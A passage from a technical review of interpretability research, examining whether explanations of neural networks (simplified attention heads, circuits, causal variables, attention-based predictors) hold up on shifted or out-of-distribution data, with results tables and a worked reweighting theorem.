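The researchers collected key and query vectors from 1,000 training sequences, found the few directions along which the vectors varied most, and kept only the part of each vector that lies along those directions. In a second version, they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

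Four directions were enough to preserve nearly 100% of the model's predictions on familiar bracket orders. On unfamiliar orders, the original model was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Clustering produced a similar gap. The familiar sequences were also short (at most 30 symbols), so Friedman and colleagues tested short and long unfamiliar sequences separately and found gaps on both.

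The directions that survive this treatment seem to carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which can be enough on some inputs but not others. After `([]`, the next closing bracket must match `(`, at depth 1. The only other opening bracket is at depth 2, so a head that can tell odd from even will find the right one. After `([{}]`, the next closing bracket must still match `(`, but a head that looks for the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth will find `{`, at depth 3. The trained models used more detailed information about depth but made similar mistakes. When they erred at moderate depths, they tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. A version with eight directions reproduced those errors, but it also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

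A third simplification gave all the attention to the token with the highest weight. It matched the original model's accuracy on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In those sequences, the original sometimes gave most attention to the correct bracket but too much to others. Someone who explained the head as "it picks out the open bracket" would therefore expect correct answers in cases where the model gets them wrong. A researcher can't correct for simplification by assuming that the original model always generalises better than the simplified one, or always worse.

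### Where the gap comes from

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. For characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it consistently less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. However, Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

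The gap was largest when the model had to use one exact piece of earlier text, such as when closing a bracket or repeating a variable name. For repeated names, simplifying one head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. That head behaved like the induction heads described earlier. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

One possible cause is that the directions came from the wrong data. Training sequences contain no examples of depth 11, so directions fitted to them need not represent it. Alternatively, the right direction may have been present in the training data but accounted for so little variation that the method discarded it. Refitting the same number of directions on shifted data would help distinguish these causes. If the gap closes, the choice of data caused it, but if it persists, variation is a poor guide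 to which directions the model depends on. This is similar to the earlier control for mean ablation, which recomputes the mean on each test set. The one-token simplification needs no such control because it uses no data, yet it still failed on deeper nesting, so an explanation can be specific to a dataset without having been fitted to one.

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which also learn their features from a sample of activations. A set of features could reconstruct familiar activations closely and still drop a weak direction that the model needs on unfamiliar inputs. In the biography classifier, removing the features that Marks and colleagues chose using the training data raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on biographies where gender was unrelated to profession. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the removed features kept roughly the same meaning, not that the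 full set of features captures everything the model uses on such biographies. A researcher could test that by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction on both kinds of data and comparing how often the model's answers change.

### Circuits tested on other versions of a task

A circuit is supposed to contain everything the model needs for a task, so proposing one is a more ambitious claim than proposing a simplified head. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. For example, they varied the "Mary and John" task by adding a third person, inserting an extra sentence, or replacing the names with labels such as "Person X".

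They kept the 5% of connections between components that scored highest on 600 prompts, then tested the circuit on 200 others. Their measure of faithfulness is:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average margin between the right name and the wrong one. "Nothing" means that activations from an altered prompt replace those of every component. A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the full model's margin and 0 if its margin is the same as that of "nothing", but scores can fall outside that range.

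These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each row is a circuit and each column is the kind of prompt used to test it:

| Circuit found on | Two people | Two people, extra sentence | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Two people, extra sentence | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Three people | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The two-person circuit scores 0.90 on its own prompts but only 0.57 when a third person appears. The three-person circuit does very well on two-person prompts. How well a circuit generalizes therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researcher started with, and a researcher could not have predicted the two-person circuit's drop from its score of 0.90.

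Swapping names for letters caused failures in both directions, in all three models. Each cell gives the score of the circuit found on that kind of prompt, then the score of the circuit found on the other kind:

| Model | Tested on letters | Tested on names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.73 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.66 |

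Rai and colleagues warn that a drop may reflect a harder task instead of a different mechanism. That seems unlikely here, because all three models get at least 98.8% of both kinds of prompt right. The drops are also larger than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. In GPT-2, scores also fell with a slower search that ablates each connection directly, from 0.90 to 0.62 on letters and from 0.94 to 0.65 on names.

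Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions across four tasks. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version's prompts. In 86 only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Both circuits worked in all nine pairs from a task about completing repeated sequences, so circuits don't always fail when the wording or difficulty changes.

A circuit may fail to transfer even if the model uses one mechanism for both versions of the prompts, because the search may not have found the best circuit for either. In GPT-2, the circuit found on the extra-sentence prompts scores only 0.56 on them. A circuit of the same size found on prompts that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") scores 0.89 on the extra-sentence prompts, so the first search missed a better circuit.

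Comparing the contents of two circuits doesn't settle the question either. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, only slightly higher than the 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Such figures can also depend on small choices in the calculation. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten top-ranked attention heads in two models and got an overlap of 0.67. Many heads had tied scores, and breaking the ties at random instead of by position reduced the overlap to 0.03.

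Their other experiment gives more direct evidence that a circuit can leave out parts that matter on other inputs. They trained models to predict the next step of short formal proofs, some of which used one logical rule while others combined several. In one model, they removed the components that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. Someone who studied only the single-rule proofs would have had no reason to include those components in a circuit.

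In these circuit experiments, unlike the nested-bracket experiment, the test data differed from the data used to find the circuit, but not necessarily from the model's training data. The circuit search didn't use letters or third persons, but both may be ordinary in the web text used to train the language model. The proof model was trained on both kinds of proof. These results therefore show that an explanation can cover only part of a model's ordinary behaviour, even on data like its training data.

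### Would broader data fix it?

One remedy is to search for the circuit on a wider mix of prompts. Rai and colleagues tried an extreme version, mixing equal parts of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object was in which box. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the circuits built for each task alone.

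Broader data can produce a circuit that works on more tasks, but the circuit may be two mechanisms combined, and you can't tell this from its high score. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the boxes circuit and 28% from both. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit sometimes failed to cover both tasks.

If one mechanism handles all the prompts, we have some reason to expect it to handle similar new ones, but if the circuit is a bundle of mechanisms, the model may use one outside the circuit for a new prompt.

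### New prompts are not the same as shifted prompts

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked whether the circuit with the higher score is the better one. They compared circuits of equal size and gave each two scores. The first, F, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the intact model's on 100 prompts. For most tasks, the second, Q, is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's. F misranks a pair if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q.

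The table covers circuits found by four search methods for four tasks in pretrained language models. Each cell gives the share of pairs misranked and, in brackets, the average difference in Q within those pairs:

| Search method | F measured with resampled values | F measured with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 44.1% (4.07 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10 points) | 37.6% (1.44 points) |
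| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87 points) | 39.9% (1.40 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96 points) | 42.9% (11.75 points) |

The 11.75-point loss is an average over misranked pairs only. Averaged over all pairs, always choosing the Edge-SP circuit with the higher F would lose about 5 points (0.429 × 11.75) compared with always choosing the better one. With resampled values, the same calculation gives about 0.3 points.

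The large figure also combines two ablation methods. Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resampled values, so in the last column F and Q disagree partly because they replace the missing signals differently. The middle column is a fairer test of F. Losses there are one or two points, and with 100 test prompts each point is one prompt, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. But in a separate experiment on circuits made by randomly swapping parts of published ones, 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points, even with resampled values.

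Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings on the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the parts that remain. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the order of 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. However, the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so it would be useful to know how often the same search can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

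None of this shows how well circuits work on shifted data, because Q uses new prompts of the same kind. Held-out prompts can expose an explanation that fits chance features of one sample, but they can't separate explanations that agree on ID data, just as the ID bracket strings can't separate EQUAL-COUNT from NESTED.

### Exposing an explanation by reweighting

The experiments so far show that explanations can fail on other data. A theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) gives conditions under which an explanation must fail. The paper covers explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data, such as credit records, but the algebra is general.

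Let W be the true model and let E be the simpler model that the explanation amounts to. Let g be the loss of E minus the loss of W on an example, so that g is positive where the explanation does worse. Suppose that:

- on the original data P, the average losses of E and W differ by at most ε₀
- in some region A of the data, the average of g is at least δ

Now make a new dataset by drawing a share λ of examples from A alone and the remaining 1 − λ from P as before. The average of g on the new data is a weighted sum of its averages on the two parts:

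average g = (1 − λ) × (average g on P) + λ × (average g on A)

The first assumption means that the average on P can't be below −ε₀, and the second puts the average on A at δ or more. Therefore:

average g ≥ −(1 − λ)ε₀ + λδ ≥ λδ − ε₀

To make the explanation worse than the model by at least Δ, set λδ − ε₀ equal to Δ and solve for λ:

λ = (Δ + ε₀) / δ

A share can't exceed 1, so this works only if Δ is no larger than δ − ε₀.

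For example, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Region A makes up 1% of the data, the explanation's error rate there is 80 percentage points higher than the model's, and the two agree everywhere else. The average difference on the original data is 0.8 points, so ε₀ = 0.01 is a safe bound. To expose a gap of 15 points, the formula gives λ = (0.15 + 0.01) / 0.8 = 0.2. Region A then makes up 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8% of the data, and the actual gap is 20.8% of 80 points, or about 16.6 points, slightly more than the 15 required.

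### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that there is a region where the explanation is badly wrong. An explanation can be simpler than the model and still be right on every input, although Li argues otherwise. In the invented network that compares two numbers, one component counts digits and the other compares values. The explanation "The network outputs yes if the first number is larger" leaves out the digit counter but correctly predicts every answer. The theorem doesn't apply to this explanation, even though the explanation would be a poor guide to what happens if someone removed a component.

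Li also describes the shift as modest and the true model as robust to it. In the example, though, the rare region becomes about 21 times more common. The theorem limits the change in the true model's loss to λ times the largest possible loss, but that limit is 20 points here. The limit is always larger than Δ, because δ can't exceed the largest possible loss. So the theorem doesn't rule out the model getting worse by more than the gap between it and the explanation.

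Strictly, the derivation requires region A to occur in the original data, since the new dataset only changes how common it is. Bracket strings with equal counts and broken nesting don't meet this requirement because they never occur in the ID data. The derivation still works if the share λ comes from another dataset on which the average of g is at least δ, but then no amount of ID data could have revealed the problem.

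The most important assumption for explanations of neural networks is that g compares both models with the right answer. The simplified head that was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested brackets has a negative g on average there, so it isn't wrong by Li's standard, even though it misdescribes the network. A researcher who wants to know what the network does should define the loss as disagreement with the network's own answers. Then g is never negative, the ε₀ term drops out, and the formula becomes λ = Δ/δ. In the example, if the explanation disagreed with the network on 80% of region A, a share of 0.19 would be enough.

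### Limiting an explanation to a stated range

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to hold everywhere. Engineers use the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the load, and the rule isn't considered false just because it fails under loads heavy enough to deform the spring. An account of how a model completes sentences with two names may be equally good within its limits. Li allows for this by distinguishing claims about a fitted model, the observed data, the population behind the data and real-world causes, each of which needs stronger support than the one before.

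I think the reply is right in principle, but it puts an obligation on the person making the claim.

The range has to be defined so that someone can tell whether an input falls within it before seeing the model's answer, as with "sequences with at most 10 open brackets". If the range is "inputs that the model handles in the usual way", any failure can be explained by calling the input unusual.

For the nested-bracket models, a claim that meets this standard might read: "On sequences of up to 30 symbols whose order of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, removing all but four directions from the second layer's keys and queries barely changes the model's predictions. On unfamiliar orders, it changes many of them." This is less exciting than "the model uses four dimensions to match brackets", but a reader can tell what would refute it. It also identifies the nearest inputs on which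 the explanation is known to fail.

A claim about a circuit should state the method used to find it as well as the range of data it covers. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting how the circuit was extracted, where the cutoff was, how ties were broken, how a random baseline scored and which checks limit the interpretation. Without these details, a second researcher who finds a different circuit can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the procedure.

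There is some disagreement about what should set the range. Rai and colleagues argue that it should be the set of examples that share a mechanism, rather than all examples grouped under one task name. They sort examples by which connections matter for each one and find a separate circuit for each group. This separated the two versions in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. On the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

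A range defined by mechanism fits the model better but is harder to use for prediction. Researchers may have to run the model and inspect what happens to tell whether a new prompt falls inside the range, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new examples to groups. A range defined by visible properties, such as length or the number of names, allows a prediction in advance but may group several mechanisms together.

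Even a well-defined range can hide the kind of region that Li's theorem exploits, if the only evidence is an average over the whole range. Reporting each recognisable group separately helps. If the explanation disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of examples in *every* group, then for any new mix of those groups with weights w_k:

disagreement = sum of w_k × (disagreement in group k) ≤ ε

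In the earlier example, the average disagreement of 0.8% looks harmless, but a separate figure for region A shows 80% disagreement. The guarantee covers changes in how common the groups are, but not changes within a group or inputs that belong to none of them.

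## Can a model's internals on in-distribution data predict its behaviour on shifted data?

Two studies have used models' internals on in-distribution data to predict behaviour on shifted data, and both did much better than chance, although an explanation limited to a stated range gives no guidance outside it. The studies seem to disagree about why this works. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, conclude that the most reliable predictions come from the parts of a model that cause its answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* gets good predictions from attention patterns that, according to ablation, don't support the predicted behaviour and sometimes work against it.

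### Interchange interventions

Huang and colleagues start from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, which they or others have tested with *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs the model on one input (the source), saves some of its activations, and writes them into the same place while the model runs on another input (the base). The researcher then checks whether the answer changes in the specific way that the hypothesis implies. Resample ablation also copies activations from another input, but does so to remove information.

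In the "Mary and John" task, the base prompt is "Mary and John were working at the shop. John decided to give a drink to", and the answer is "Mary". The hypothesis is that the model computes a variable V, which records whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. In the source prompt, Anna and Paul are working together and Anna gives something away, so the answer is "Paul", the second name. If the researcher inserts V from the source run into the base run, the model should answer "John", the second name in the base prompt, even though John is the giver. If it still answers "Mary", either the hypothesis is wrong or V is stored somewhere else.

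V is unlikely to be a single neuron. Huang and colleagues locate it with a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a set of directions and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

new activation = base activation − (base's part along V's directions) + (source's part along V's directions)

Gradient descent adjusts the directions so that as many swaps as possible produce the answer the hypothesis implies. The share of swaps that do is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

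### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Once they have located V, Huang and colleagues use it to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, has answered a new input correctly. In one shifted version of the names task, the characters have the names of ancient Chinese poets. *Counterfactual simulation* works like this:

1. Run the model on the shifted prompt and note its answer. Suppose it gives the second name.
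2. Save the value of V from that run.
3. Insert this value into a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as the one about Mary and John.
4. Check whether the model now gives the second name in the familiar prompt, "John".
5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer.

The familiar prompts differ in everything except the inserted value, so a high score means V determines the answer whatever else is in the activations. Huang and colleagues reason that an answer is more likely to be correct if the model reached it by the same mechanism that produced its earlier correct answers.

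This version of the method can give a wrong answer a high score. If V holds the wrong value and still controls the output, the model will give the wrong name on the shifted prompt and the matching name on the familiar ones. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to come from the shifted prompt, which would expose the error. But anyone who can work out the position from the prompt already knows the right answer and doesn't need to predict whether the model got it.

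*Value probing* takes less computation because it doesn't rerun the model on many familiar prompts. The researcher trains a linear classifier to read the value of V from its directions, using familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. On a new input, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "first" 98% and "second" 2%, the score is 0.98. A split of 55% and 45% gives a score of 0.55, and the model's answer is more doubtful.

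Huang and colleagues hope that this score will also be low when V lies far from any familiar value. A linear classifier doesn't guarantee this, because with two values its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, even in regions where it had no training examples.

### Results on five tasks

The four tasks besides the names task were to decide whether a price fell between two bounds, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked where a passage came from. Each task had two shifts. Across the tasks, these included typing errors, a different currency symbol and an extra answer option reading "The correct answer is A".

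Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task, not to the model's training data. They changed details that shouldn't affect how to solve the task and kept the changes that lowered accuracy. Llama has presumably seen plenty of pound signs in training, so these inputs are unfamiliar mainly compared with the prompts used to find V.

The table compares the two new methods with two older ones, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is based on the probability the model gives to its own output. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, here at the last token of the prompt. The scores are AUROCs for ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Each cell gives the in-distribution result, then the shifted result, for seven of the ten shifts. The confidence results use the best of four versions each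 time.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Cities: new prompt language | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
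| Cities: examples from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| MMLU: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

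Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. The correctness probe did better than counterfactual simulation on ID data for three of the five tasks, but it did worse on every shift in the table. For those three tasks, choosing the method with the better ID result would have meant choosing the one that did worse under shift.

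In the city task, when both examples in the prompt were Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89% and one confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90. With cities in Suriname, a larger shift, accuracy was 72% and the same score's AUROC fell to 0.69. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 for all seven countries tested.

These gains depend partly on how the researcher scores the output. For the new currency symbol, counterfactual simulation scores 0.86 if the researcher extracts the "yes" or "no" from the model's reply, which requires knowing what a right answer looks like. It scores only 0.62 if the researcher uses the probabilities of the first tokens instead.

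Huang and colleagues attribute the results to reading causal features, but the method of reading them matters too. With Chinese names, moving the correctness probe from the last token to V's location raised its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.81. In the Harry Potter task, where the causal variable is already at the last token, both kinds of probe scored about 0.65 on the reworded request, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.77. A classifier trained on familiar data can therefore predict poorly on shifted data even when it reads causal features.

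### Predicting a rule from attention

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* predicts which rule a whole model follows, using only the model's attention on ID data. Among the 180 bracket models with two or three layers, the simplest predictor is whether a model has a head that tracks broken nesting on ID strings. Of the models with such a head, 96% followed NESTED, meaning they scored above 50% on OOD strings. But only 68% of the models that followed NESTED had such a head, so lacking one is much weaker evidence against NESTED than having one is for it.

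For the models that turn statements into questions, the corresponding figures are 76% and 85%. Of the 79 models, 59 have a head that attends to the main auxiliary, so about 45 of those 59 follow the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. The head's presence helps predict which rule a model follows, but most of the models, about 53 of the 79, follow the hierarchical rule overall.

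The researchers then tested predictions on models not used for fitting. They compared the head with two other predictors. One was a classifier that used 15 numbers describing a model's attention, such as the largest weight and the share going to the end of the string, but had no information about where the nesting was broken. The other used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). The random splits used 150 of the 270 bracket models for fitting and 120 for testing. In a harder test, the researchers held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay.

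| Predictor | Bracket models, random splits | Bracket models, held-out setting | Question models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks the structure | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 | All identical |

The scores are again AUROCs, but computed over models instead of answers. In the random splits, training settings are a better predictor than attention. This is partly because the splits include one-layer models, which are easy to rank correctly since they never learn NESTED or have a head that tracks nesting.

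The 0.54 is little evidence of a failure to generalise to new settings, because this predictor has almost no information for ranking the 30 models in a held-out group. Those models share the same depth and weight decay, so the only one of the three settings that varies among them is the number of heads, which has no significant effect on the rule. Their starting weights and data order also vary and do affect the rule, but the predictor doesn't include them.

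The values of 0.73 and 0.75 are more useful because they show that attention carries information about the rule even among models trained in nearly the same way. The question models support this, since they all share one configuration and their attention still predicts the rule moderately well.

### Predicting answers and predicting models

The two sets of results are compatible because Huang and colleagues compare different inputs to one model, while the bracket and question studies compare different models, describing each by its typical attention over many inputs.

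Suppose some training runs produce an early layer that records nesting depth. Later layers use this record to apply the NESTED rule, and one head also uses it to form a sign-matching pattern that slightly interferes with the rule. Across models, the pattern will correlate with NESTED because both depend on the depth record, but ablating the head will make a model follow NESTED more closely. The researchers compare such correlations to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller response without claiming that the hair causes it.

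The same head may be useless for predicting individual answers. If it shows its pattern on every OOD string, the pattern can't be used to tell which strings the model gets right. That requires something that varies from input to input, as V does in the names task.

The predictions also fail under different conditions. A correctness probe relies on a correlation across inputs, so a change in the inputs can break it. The attention predictor does not use the OOD inputs but relies on a correlation across training runs, so a change in how the models are trained can break it. Holding out a combination of depth and weight decay is a mild test of this, and changing the architecture or training data would be a harder test.

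### Estimating generalisation in vision models

Several papers from 2026 rank image classifiers by how well they should handle shifted images. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a circuit for each class of image in different domains, such as photographs and sketches. They then compare the circuits as graphs:

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

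A high score means that the model uses much the same circuit to recognise a dog in a sketch as in a photograph, and a different circuit to recognise a horse. Across 48 models, including vision transformers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, against 0.58 for a common measure that compares activations instead of circuits. Banerjee and colleagues argue that two models can compute nearly identical activations through different circuits, and that only the circuits reveal this difference.

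They also prove a guarantee about rankings. If two models' scores differ by m on average, with variance σ² across domains, the probability that M random domains put them in the wrong order is at most:

σ² / (M × m²)

With m = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the limit is 10% for 40 domains but 100% for four, which guarantees nothing. More importantly, the theorem is about the order of the scores, not the order of the accuracies. To connect them, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher score. They don't prove this, and the correlation of 0.88 suggests that it is only approximately true, unless sampling error explains the entire gap between 0.88 and 1.

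In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) study how to choose a vision transformer for new, unlabelled images and how to detect when a deployed one starts to fail. To detect failure, they measure how far the model's circuit on new images has moved from its circuit on familiar ones. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Inside-Out*, average improvements in correlation over existing measures were 13.4% for choosing a model and 34.1% for monitoring.

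Plain ID accuracy is a harder baseline to beat. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives results for 12 pairs of domains drawn from photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaged over these pairs, the rank correlation with OOD accuracy is 0.88 for ID accuracy and 0.90 for one of the new circuit measures. The circuit measure is better at predicting the size of the differences in OOD accuracy, with an average R² of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for ID accuracy.

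Both correlations are so high partly because the pool includes groups of models that almost any sensible measure would separate. Models trained from scratch averaged 48% accuracy on familiar images and 20% on shifted ones, while those built on one version of CLIP averaged 92% and 70%. As with the bracket models, a stronger test would compare models with the same pretraining and similar ID accuracy.

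In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measure the geometry of the activations that ID images of each object produce. They use it like a medical biomarker, to warn of failure, and do not try to find the mechanism behind it. They report that the geometry predicts performance on shifted data more reliably than ID accuracy does.

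### Is prediction enough?

People who test explanations by causal intervention don't count a biomarker as an explanation. Huang and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. In their experiments, many features predicted correctness on in-distribution data, but few still did after a shift, and those few were mostly the ones with causal effects on the answer.

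*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* defends the opposite standard. It takes an instrumentalist view of science, which judges a theory by how well it predicts observations, whether or not its concepts correspond to real mechanisms. By this standard, a nesting rule is part of a good account of a model if researchers can use the rule's traces in the attention to predict the model's answers.

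They also doubt that causal tests are as decisive as they seem. An ablation result often fits several explanations, and telling them apart takes many more ablations. Interventions can also have side effects. They give the example of a gene-editing technique that activates p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Cells in which p53 works badly are more likely to survive the editing, so an experiment on cancer genes can end up with an unrepresentative set of cells.

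However, their own results show a problem with judging explanations only by how well they predict. The general attention statistics predict the bracket rule slightly better than the interpretable head does, although they include nothing about nesting. In the random splits, depth, number of heads and weight decay predict it better than either, but a list of these settings would not explain how a model handles brackets.

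*Position*, the June 2026 paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (including Naomi Saphra, who also co-wrote the bracket study), sets a more demanding standard. It argues that explanations should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. It treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because someone can make predictions by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives them. Its example of a better kind of prediction comes from Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long and inferred that some moth must have a tongue long enough to pollinate it. He made this prediction more than four decades before anyone found the moth.

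How much the missing cause matters depends on what the prediction is for. A developer choosing between finished bracket models can use a sign-matching head as evidence of NESTED without knowing what the head does. But ablating the head to weaken NESTED will probably strengthen the rule instead. There is also little reason to expect that training a model to show the pattern would teach it the rule.

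The bracket researchers propose prediction as an addition to existing tests, and accept that full understanding needs several levels of analysis. Their tasks have known rules, and they found the correlations by training hundreds of small models, which isn't practical with large language models. They also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

Huang and colleagues need only one model, but they must know something about its mechanism in advance, and their search assumes that V lies along linear directions. They also found that some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. For MMLU, they knew little more than that the questions were multiple-choice. Counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence on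 ID questions (0.79 against 0.81) but slightly better with the misleading extra option (0.81 against 0.77), so even a partial account of the mechanism helped somewhat.
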